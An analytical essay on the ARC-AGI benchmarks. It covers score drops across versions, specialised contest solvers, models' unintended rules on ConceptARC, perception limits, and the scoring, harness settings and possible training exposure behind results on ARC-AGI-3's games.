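One could also plot a model's score on hidden puzzles against the length of its reasoning. If practice has largely replaced working things out, the model should do well with very little reasoning. In one case from ARC Prize, Gemini 3 Pro solved a puzzle with 96 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro may have needed so few because the puzzle was easy or because it was familiar.

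CompressARC is at the other extreme. It has only 76,000 parameters, which start at random values, and it trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. According to ARC Prize, it solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles. Its developers had seen other puzzles, though, and chose a design that suits grids. So a system can solve some puzzles without practising on others, but going from 20% to over 90% seems to take much more knowledge, reasoning or both.

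The foundation thinks reasoning models have some real ability to adapt, but only within domains that their training covers well. That view fits the evidence better than either extreme. If it's right, practice reduces how much a model has to adapt, and test-time reasoning does the rest. The foundation also says that people's reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. That overstates the contrast, because people also reason much better about things they know.

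### Why do scores fall with each new version?

If models depend on familiar puzzles, their scores should drop when the puzzles change. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, compares seven systems on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. All seven did worse on ARC-AGI-2, losing between 23% and 77% of their ARC-AGI-1 scores. The released version of o3 dropped even more, from 53% to under 3%.

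But ARC-AGI-2 was harder as well as newer. The foundation estimates that people take about ten times as long to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle as an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Longer puzzles would lower a model's score even if it had practised on neither version. For example, a solver that gets each step right 90% of the time completes three steps in a row 73% of the time, but ten in a row only 35% of the time.

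On average, people solved about the same share of puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 as in ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, although the two studies recruited and paid people differently. So the new puzzles mostly made people slower, whereas o3 solved almost none of them. This difference is real, but it could have come from o3's lack of practice on the new puzzles or from an inability to keep a long chain of reasoning on track.

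Testing models on new puzzles as hard as the old ones would distinguish between these explanations. *PotARCin* (2026) compares performance on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles and on 50 new puzzles in the same grid format. GPT-5.4, at low reasoning effort, solved 84.2% of the old puzzles and 31.0% of the new ones. Heavy exposure to the old puzzles would produce a drop of that size. But the public training puzzles are also ARC-AGI-1's easy ones, so the drop is evidence against the model only to the extent that people find the new puzzles equally easy.

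The change to ARC-AGI-3 is even harder to interpret, because the format, the abilities involved and the scoring method all changed at once. The best model scored 0.5% at launch.

Later recoveries in scores are ambiguous too. By the time Claude Opus 5 passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, developers had had more than a year to train models on its public puzzles and make similar ones. Scores from models finished before a version came out don't have this problem, but they are the most affected by the designers' search for puzzles that current models fail.

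## Can the puzzles be solved by narrow methods or unintended rules?

If solving ARC puzzles requires general ability, programs that can only solve these puzzles should score low. Contest entrants have been building such programs since 2020, and several have scored much higher than that.

### Searching through hand-written operations

Johan Wind won the 2020 contest with a brute-force program that solved about 20% of the private puzzles. Wind wrote a set of grid operations by hand, such as picking out a grid's largest object, and the program tried chains of them. If a chain reproduced the example pairs, the program ran it on the test grid.

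The program learned nothing from data. Wind supplied its knowledge when he chose the operations, so any cleverness in it was his. He hadn't seen the private puzzles, but the program solved a fifth of them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* suggests this is partly because most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take only one or two steps of reasoning, so short chains of operations can solve some of them.

### Training on the test puzzle

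In 2024, a team called the ARChitects solved 53.5% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the best result for an open-source entry. The team trained an existing language model further on ARC puzzles, then trained it again on each test puzzle, a step called test-time training.

A test puzzle has only about three example pairs to train on, so the system makes many altered copies by rotating or mirroring all the grids or swapping their colours. It trains the model on these copies until the model reproduces the example outputs well. The model then answers several altered copies of the test grid, and the system undoes the alterations and picks the answer that is most consistent across the copies. It resets the model to its original parameters before the next puzzle.

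NVARC, which won the 2025 contest with 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, extended this method. ARC Prize says it combines a model like the ARChitects' with parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a much smaller network. It also relied heavily on machine-made puzzles. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples, and entries that ran within the contest's limits had between 660 million and 8 billion parameters.

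These systems are specialised, but the language models inside them had already been trained on a great deal of text, so some of their success may come from general knowledge. Networks that start with random parameters and are never trained on text are a better test of what a narrow method can do.

### Small networks without pretraining

CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, goes furthest in this direction, since it trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It relies on the idea that finding a pattern is much the same as finding a short description. A description that uses the puzzle's rule can be far shorter than one that lists every cell. Training rewards the network for reproducing the puzzle's grids and penalises it for the amount of information it needs to do so. The network fills in the missing grid as part of the same description. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that this takes about 20 minutes a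 puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, repeatedly revises a proposed answer, using a separate set of numbers as working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times and then the answer. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), an analysis of the published model, found that a good part of the score came from voting. Combining 1,000 answers to altered copies of a puzzle raised first-try accuracy by almost 11 points.

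*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treats each grid as a picture. Its network, VARC, places the grid at a random position and size on a larger canvas, so that it learns to recognise patterns at any position or size. VARC's design also favours connections between neighbouring cells. These assumptions are close to the Core Knowledge of objects and space that Chollet allows, though here the developers built them in. VARC then uses test-time training, which takes about 70 seconds a puzzle.

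| System | Parameters | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's program (2020) | None learned | None | About 20% (private) | – |
| ARChitects (2024) | Up to 8 billion | General text, ARC puzzles, the test puzzle's examples | 53.5% (private) | – |
| NVARC (2025) | Up to 8 billion | The same, plus many machine-made puzzles | – | 24% (private) |
| CompressARC (2025) | 76,000 | The test puzzle alone | 20% (public) | 4% |
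| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025) | 27 million | Examples from 960 puzzles, including the test puzzles | 32% (semi-private) | 2% (semi-private) |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7 million | Examples from ARC puzzles, including the test puzzles | 45% (public) | 8% |
| VARC (2025) | 18 million | 400 training puzzles, about 400,000 generated pairs, the test puzzle's examples | 54.5% (public) | – |

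A group of VARC networks voting together reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, about the average for the paid online workers in LeGris and colleagues' study.

### What carried the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score?

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model attracted millions of views online in June 2025. Sapient, a research company in Singapore, claimed that the model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and credited its brain-inspired design, in which a slow "planner" module guides a fast "worker" module. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which is the figure in the table. ARC Prize thought the drop was larger than usual, but it would have expected the score to collapse if the model had only fitted the public puzzles.

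The foundation then ran an ablation study, which removes or changes one part of a system at a time to see the effect on the score.

| Change | Result on the public puzzles |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the two modules | Within about 5 points of the original |
| The network trained with one pass over its answer instead of two | About 13 points lower |
| The network trained with one pass instead of eight | About half the score |
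| Training used only the 400 evaluation puzzles' examples, without the other 560 puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |
| Training used 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best result |

The transformer, the standard design for language models, did nearly as well without any tuning. The two modules also used more computation than the transformer, which may account for some of the remaining gap. So the modules, which Sapient had advertised, made little difference. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two other ablation studies that also found the separate modules weren't the main reason for the model's performance.

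Repeated revision mattered much more, mainly during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both made only one pass during testing.

The fourth row of the table is the most relevant to generality. Most of the model's score came from training on the test puzzles' own examples, and practice on other puzzles added only about 10 points. This is allowed, since every solver may study the examples and the model never saw the test answers during training, but it means the model learned little that carried over from one puzzle to another. ARC Prize concludes that the method is a form of test-time training, in which the network's parameters store a program for each puzzle. ARC Prize guesses that training on one puzzle at a time would lower the score to about CompressARC's level, though it didn't run that experiment.

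Unlike a human solver, the model also can't attempt a puzzle that arrives after training has finished. When it answers, it receives the test grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, but not the example pairs, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with which code.

The Tiny Recursive Model also uses codes, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* found that its score fell to zero when the researchers blanked or scrambled them. This is weak evidence of a narrow method, because the code is the model's only source of information about which rule to apply. A person who saw the test grid without the examples would also score close to zero.

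### Do specialised systems match general ones?

Until late 2024, specialised systems did far better than general ones. The ARChitects' 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 was about ten times GPT-4o's score. OpenAI's o3-preview overtook them that December, and a year later general models were also ahead on ARC-AGI-2. When NVARC won the 2025 ARC Prize contest with 24%, ARC Prize had already measured 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for Poetiq's software running on Gemini 3 Pro. NVARC cost $0.20 a puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Claude Opus 4.5 and about $30 for Poetiq's system. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by February 2026.

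General models are no longer clearly ahead of every system built for the contest. In the December 2026 results, the winning system, Fields Model, did about as well on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as Claude Opus 5 had on the semi-private ones.

The small networks without pretraining are still far behind large models. The best of those above scores 8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles, a network of this kind with a different memory design has reached about 81%, compared with Claude Opus 5's 97.5% on the semi-private ones. If the open-source AI in Fields Model includes a pretrained language model, as earlier winning entries did, part of the system's score may come from the same general knowledge that large models have.

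A system entered for this one contest has scored 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so that score can't by itself establish that a system is useful for anything else. This makes the argument from special cases much stronger than it was when specialised programs scored 20%. The score alone doesn't show whether Claude Opus 5 relies on a narrow method.

At least one of the specialised systems, CompressARC, works out its answers instead of retrieving stored ones. It starts with random numbers and finds a new rule from about three examples. On the puzzles it solves, it would do well by Chollet's definition, since it has few priors and gets hardly any experience. But it lacks range, because its developers designed it for coloured grids. Its success fits Pfister and Jud's complaint that all the puzzles belong to one type of problem.

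### What extra examples can buy

An experiment with VARC shows that practice can easily reverse a ranking. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new grid puzzles and unlimited examples of each. They tested eight openly available general models on 1,600 such puzzles, giving each model three example pairs and ten test grids per puzzle. They also trained VARC from scratch on the same three pairs per puzzle, without test-time training or voting.

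The best general model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right, and VARC got 17.6%. When Mondorf and colleagues trained VARC on 24 examples of each puzzle instead of three, its score rose to 77.4%, higher than that of any general model they had tested.

VARC's higher final score is misleading as a measure of reasoning, because VARC had eight times as many examples of each rule as Qwen3.5-27B. When both had the same number, VARC did much worse. Even that comparison isn't entirely fair to VARC, since Qwen3.5-27B had already learned from an enormous amount of other material. The test also left out the large commercial models, which might well have scored higher.

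### Asking models for their rules

A general model could also reach a right answer through a rule the puzzle's designer didn't intend. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has studied this with ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles meant to be easy for people. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 did much worse than people, and that the version of GPT-4 that could read images did substantially worse than the text version.

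By 2025 the best scores were close to people's, so the group looked at how the models got them. Beger and colleagues gave all 480 test grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one try at each grid and had to state its rule in words with its answer. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples. They did the same with rules that people had written in an earlier study.

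The table gives results for models that received the puzzles as text, used a medium amount of reasoning and could run Python code. The people saw coloured grids.

| Solver | Right answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
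| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

*The last four columns are shares of the right answers.*

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the numbers that occurred least often and chose the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour. In another, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of a pile. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule doesn't measure depth, but it often works because other shapes hide parts of the bottom one.

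### How much do the unintended rules matter?

Most of o3's right answers came with the intended rule. If right answers counted only when they came with the intended rule, o3 would score 55% on the whole test. People would score between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of their unclear or missing rules were the intended ones. So o3 would probably go from slightly ahead of people to behind them, though perhaps not far behind.

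The comparison between 27% and 7% is also less certain because some human rules were not classified. If all of these were unintended or wrong, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%. This is very unlikely, since a person who writes an unclear explanation may still have understood the puzzle. The comparison also lacks human rules for wrong answers.

The rule a model states may not reveal how it found its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, and found that it did in over 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was right. A model could still have found the answer some other way and then written a rule to fit, which people can do too.

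The models also varied in how they solved a given puzzle. When the researchers ran a sample of the tests three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases, although the overall share of rules in each category hardly changed.

Three examples can never rule out every alternative rule, and a solver who finds an unintended rule that fits them all has done what the instructions asked. The problem is that such a rule may fail on new grids. Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles each have ten test grids, which help detect this because a rule that works by luck is unlikely to work on all ten.

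Qwen3.5-27B got at least one test grid right in 93% of these puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. It seems to have often had a rule that was only partly right, or to have used different rules for different grids of the same puzzle. Careless slips could also explain part of this gap. A solver who always knew the rule but got 13% of the grids wrong through carelessness would get all ten right about a quarter of the time, but would get 87% of the grids right overall, compared with 63.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. Most of the puzzles were solvable, since at least one model got all ten grids right in 69% of them.

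Mondorf and colleagues also found signs of real abstraction inside the models. They recorded a model's internal activity after it read a puzzle's examples and checked whether related puzzles produced similar activity. In 73% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance, activity in Qwen3.5-27B's middle layers was more similar for two puzzles that needed the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, than for two that needed different operations. The figure barely changed when they compared only puzzles that looked similar.

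The model therefore represents something like "move an object" across puzzles with quite different rules. It grouped puzzles less strongly by the designers' concepts, such as inside and outside. These are correlations, and the researchers haven't shown that the model uses this information to produce its answers.

### Would people do the same with digits?

About 4% of the human rules that Beger and colleagues could classify were also unintended, and 5% were wrong. The gap between people and models might be smaller if both saw the puzzles in the same form. The models received digits, and many of their unintended rules relied on the digits' order or on whether they were odd or even, which people looking at colours could not notice. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if given digits, and say that nobody has tested this.

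The share of Gemini's right answers that came with unintended rules fell from 20% with text to 4% with images, while o3's share stayed at about 20%. But Gemini solved only 28 of the 480 grids from images, so the 4% figure isn't reliable. And o3 could run image-processing code, which may have turned the pictures back into numbers.

Beger and colleagues answer that their argument doesn't depend on what people would do with digits. Others had taken high scores on puzzles in digit form as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and Beger and colleagues argue that the scores alone don't justify this. This is a good reply to a claim about humanlike reasoning but a weaker one to a claim about general intelligence, since a machine could be intelligent without seeing the same patterns as people. A rule based on colour numbers is still a poor sign, because it would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

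These results come from 2025 models tested on puzzles simpler than ARC-AGI's. Newer models may rely on unintended rules less often, or they may have become better at finding ones that work.

### Seeing and reasoning

The models scored far lower on images than on text. Without Python, o3 scored 77% on text but 6% on images, and the other two models scored about 5% on images. With Python, o3 reached 29% on images.

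The models' stated rules suggest that they understood more puzzles than they answered correctly. With images and Python, o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the test grids but answered only 29% correctly. Gemini gave it for 23.5% and answered 6% correctly. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, put an object slightly out of place or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found visual errors of this kind in about half of o3's image tasks and over three quarters of Gemini's. A score can therefore underestimate a model's reasoning as well as overestimate it.

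Even with text, producing the answer can be difficult in itself. In the "clean up" puzzles, the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce the rest of a large grid exactly. People got 89% of these right and o3 got 47%. In the counting puzzles, where the answer is often a short row of cells, people got 61% and o3 got 80%. Formatting also affects scores. Claude Sonnet 4's score without Python would rise from 60% to 72.5%, about the human average, if answers in the wrong format were accepted.

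Wang, Huang and colleagues argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) that perception explains most of the difference in performance between people and models that read images. They tested this on three sets of visual puzzles similar to ARC. A model first described each image in words without seeing the others, so the descriptions couldn't reveal a pattern linking the images. A model then tried to solve the puzzle with the help of these descriptions.

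Models did significantly better when given descriptions of the images than with the images alone. A weaker model using a stronger model's descriptions scored close to the stronger model, which suggests that the stronger model's main advantage was in perceiving the images. The researchers also read the models' working and traced about 80% of failures to perception errors.

Better vision would probably fix fewer than the 80% of failures that Wang and colleagues attributed to perception. They assigned each failure to its earliest mistake, and perception comes before reasoning, so a failure counted as perceptual even if the model would also have missed the rule after reading the image correctly. The experiment in which one model supplied the descriptions for another is better evidence because it avoids this problem.

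It is also hard to separate perception from reasoning. The model that wrote the descriptions had instructions to look for objects, shapes and colours, the things people notice. Deciding that a group of cells is one object is part of the Core Knowledge that ARC-AGI is supposed to draw on, and it is most of what solving some puzzles requires.

Poor perception can explain why a model that reasons well gets a low score, but it doesn't remove the concern about right answers reached through unintended rules. It also matters less for the best-known ARC-AGI scores, because nearly all of them come from puzzles given as text. A model given rows of digits doesn't have to recognise colours and grid sizes in a picture, though it still has to work out which cells lie above one another. Wang and colleagues point out that people find the puzzles far harder in this form. A model that solves over 90% of them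 from digits is doing something most people would find very difficult, even if some of its rules aren't the ones the designers intended.

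## Does success on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games settle the matter?

In ARC-AGI-3's games, the player has to find information by acting, whereas a grid puzzle gives the solver all the information at once and lets them check a rule against the examples before answering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has now completed nearly all the games in one of its two official tests. How much this shows about general intelligence depends on which test one counts and how unfamiliar the games were to Astra.

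### How a game works

Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn, the player sees the grid, or a short sequence of grids showing movement, and makes one move. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the possible moves are five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, and each game allows only some of these. Nothing changes between moves, so thinking slowly is no disadvantage.

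No text explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is deliberately easy and works as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned, so someone who got through the first level by luck will probably get stuck.

In the public game cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to realise that the pattern at the top left is a target, then turn and dip the container until the result matches. The games have four-character codes because their real names would give hints.

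The foundation also checked that nobody could win by pressing keys at random. A program made a million random moves in each game, and the game passed only if the program beat no level except the tutorial.

### How new are the hidden games?

Designers had to make each game different from existing video games and from the other games in the set. To check that games in the set differ from each other, *ARC-AGI-3* gives a practical test: two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as their separate solutions combined.

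This is a lenient test. Suppose each game's solution takes 100 lines of code. The pair fails only if a program of 100 lines or fewer solves both games, so that the second game needs no extra code. If solving the second game took ten more lines, the total would be 110 and the pair would pass. Yet in terms of Chollet's formula, a system that had mastered the first game would start the second with about 90% of the solution. The designers may have been stricter in practice, since colleagues reviewed each idea before anyone built it.

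Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The public games are deliberately easier. The other 110, which are hidden, use a wider range of mechanics, with little overlap, and the foundation describes them as out-of-distribution relative to the public games. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one.

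The foundation excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores prove, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

The hidden games still have the same grid and controls as the public ones, the same progression from a tutorial level to harder levels, and the same studio behind them. Someone who had played all 25 public games would find a hidden game's rules new but would know a good deal about what to expect.

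### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people. The current version of the paper, from April 2026, gives this formula for each level:

Level score = [the smaller of 1.15 and (human moves ÷ model's moves)]²

If the human figure is 10 moves and the model takes 100, the ratio is 0.1, which is squared to give a score of 1% for the level. A model that takes twice the human figure gets 25%. The foundation squares the ratio so that trying everything until something works earns very little.

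In practice, the model in this example would get nothing. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, or 50 moves in this case. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a player has to finish each level to reach the next, so a model that is slow to understand a game but would then play it well could lose much more than that.

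Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on, for a total of 15. A model that finishes only the first three levels can get at most 6/15, or 40%, however fast it was. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Because the ratio can go up to 1.15, a model can make up for slow levels with fast ones. The paper's text limits a level's score to 115%, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. Either way, a model can't score above 100% on a game.

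The human baseline has become easier to match since the launch. It was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported in March. The April paper uses the "upper-median" player, the middle one among those who finished the level, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. If the second-best player took 10 moves and the upper-median player took 15, a model that took 15 would have scored 44% under the old rule and would score 100% under the new one.

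Each level's median excludes people who failed that level. The newsletter writer Alberto claims in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score over 90%. That is hard to reconcile with the foundation's study, in which people finished only 42% of the public games they played. A typical player would lose many points on levels they never completed.

### How fast did the scores rise?

The next table gives official scores under ARC Prize's standard conditions. The December figures come from Faisal.

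| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

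In July, Alberto said that if the trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. They did so sooner if Astra's other score of 99.9% counts.

The scoring probably makes the improvement look more sudden than it was. A model that finishes every level but takes three times as many moves as people gets 11%, while one that takes 26% more moves than people gets 63%. A model that finishes only the first of five levels gets at most 7%, however well it understood that level. So a moderate improvement in working out rules could raise the score a great deal.

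### What does the model keep between moves?

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's staff, since the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. They traced much of the low score to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back.

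According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, 175,000 characters can hold only about 40 screens.

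OpenAI ran the model with two settings that any customer can use. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, condenses the older part of a long conversation instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepts most of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings available to all customers. He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thinks this is acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. The headline's comparison is unfair, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on hidden ones.

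ARC Prize now tests models in both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the visible notes it selects to carry forward. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and uses OpenAI's compaction. Neither harness includes an explanation of the games.

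The last row is odd because, if "none" means that the model does no hidden reasoning, there was no reasoning to keep. The jump from 35.2% to 96.7% must then have come from how the adapter handles the game's history. Fox and co-authors, whose work won the 2026 contest's first prize for papers, also focused on history. According to Faisal, their method gives a model a complete record of what it saw and did, which it can search by writing code.

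### Which score answers the question?

ARC Prize gives two reasons for keeping the Standard harness. It tests every company's model under the same conditions, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions. On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the task, and Astra's score of 62.7% shows that the model often does this badly.

The argument for the 99.9% figure is that people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A person playing under conditions closer to the Standard harness would forget everything between moves and have to rely on notes, and might do poorly for reasons that have little to do with learning ability.

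The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but the Provider Adapter seems a fairer test of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because it removes a handicap that human players didn't have and, as far as anyone has reported, adds no knowledge of the games.

Constantin's headline goes too far in crediting Astra's near-perfect score to the harness rather than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same two settings and got only 38.3% on easier games. Good memory let Astra use its abilities, but it helped the weaker model much less.

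The foundation distrusts harnesses because they can also add knowledge of their own. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried these harnesses on the rest. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 rose from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. But TR87 wasn't one of the original three, so this example suggests that the harness carried over to some games and not to others.

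### What did the models do in the games?

The games are more informative than the puzzles because every move is recorded. Before Astra, ARC Prize studied 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. AI tools compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

Most often, the models identified what a move did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined these actions to copy the target.

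Models sometimes won a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered. Beger and colleagues found a similar problem on grid puzzles, where models reached right answers using unintended rules. A game with several levels can expose such mistakes, because a wrong rule that works on one level often fails on the next.

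Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer moves per level on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, so this compares Astra with the typical successful player. It could hardly have done this without working out the rules quickly.

ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even in games they finished, but it acknowledges that this was wrong for the leading models. Once one of them "understands" a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

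Astra's notes also suggest that it was working out rules. In a game about mechanisms that extend and retract, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of the parts. Other notes recorded positions, the direction the player was facing, and which grid spot controlled each part. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and packed in more information. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections.

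In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat, a third to predict the patrols and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Human players had no such tools, so Astra's results in this test can't be compared with theirs, but the runs show that Astra tested its understanding of the game against new observations.

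All this is good evidence that Astra was not simply replaying stored solutions. It is weaker evidence about where Astra's methods came from, because a system that had practised on thousands of similar games might also have learned to write compact notes, try each key early on and look for a target in the corner.

The move count also excludes thinking, so a model can imagine thousands of moves before making one without penalty. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they tried, plus bonuses. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did but cost far more to run.

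### What could prior exposure explain?

The public games are the most obvious source of practice. ARC Prize released a preview of three of them in July 2025, more than a year before Astra, and had counted over a million plays of ARC-AGI-3 by the time it analysed GPT-5.5. Training on these games would teach a model the format and some common mechanics, but not the solutions to the hidden games, which have different rules.

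Knowledge of other video games probably explains less of the rise in scores. Many models have learned from an enormous amount of writing about games, but this knowledge often hindered GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. One of them mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks. Scores then rose from under 1% to over 60% within months, though the amount of writing about video games did not suddenly increase.

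Deliberate training on similar games could explain much more. The mass-production loop that the foundation describes for grid puzzles would also work for games. Checking answers might be easier, because a game program already detects when the player has won. The foundation has also published its software for building and running the games, and that software can show more than 1,000 screens a second. A developer could use this or similar software to produce new games and let a model play them millions of times.

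Some evidence suggests that preparing for this kind of game helps on hidden ones. In the 2025 preview contest, Tufa Labs won with a small network that learned during play which moves changed the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, while the leading general models were below 1% on the full benchmark the following spring. In the December 2026 results, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the Standard harness. The tests differ in their games and conditions, so these scores don't show which system is better. But a team that set out to win this contest scored over 70%, so a score in that range can't by itself show that a system is general.

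Claude Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 may also come from training on similar games. Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public and hasn't explained the gain. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on this genre of game, but his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

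Information about the semi-private games could also have leaked through repeated testing. ARC Prize's earlier tests of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sent screens from the games to OpenAI's servers, but not the rules or solutions. There is no sign that OpenAI kept a record of those sessions, and a record would have been of limited use because it would have contained only screens and the models seldom got far.

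GPT-6.2 Astra's results are more open to this doubt. Astra had played the semi-private games in at least twelve runs in September, and in some runs it finished nearly all of them, so by December OpenAI's servers had handled complete solutions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter, but if OpenAI had trained it on those sessions, the games would no longer have been new to it. The earlier 99.9% is therefore better evidence than the later 100% of how a model copes with unfamiliar games.

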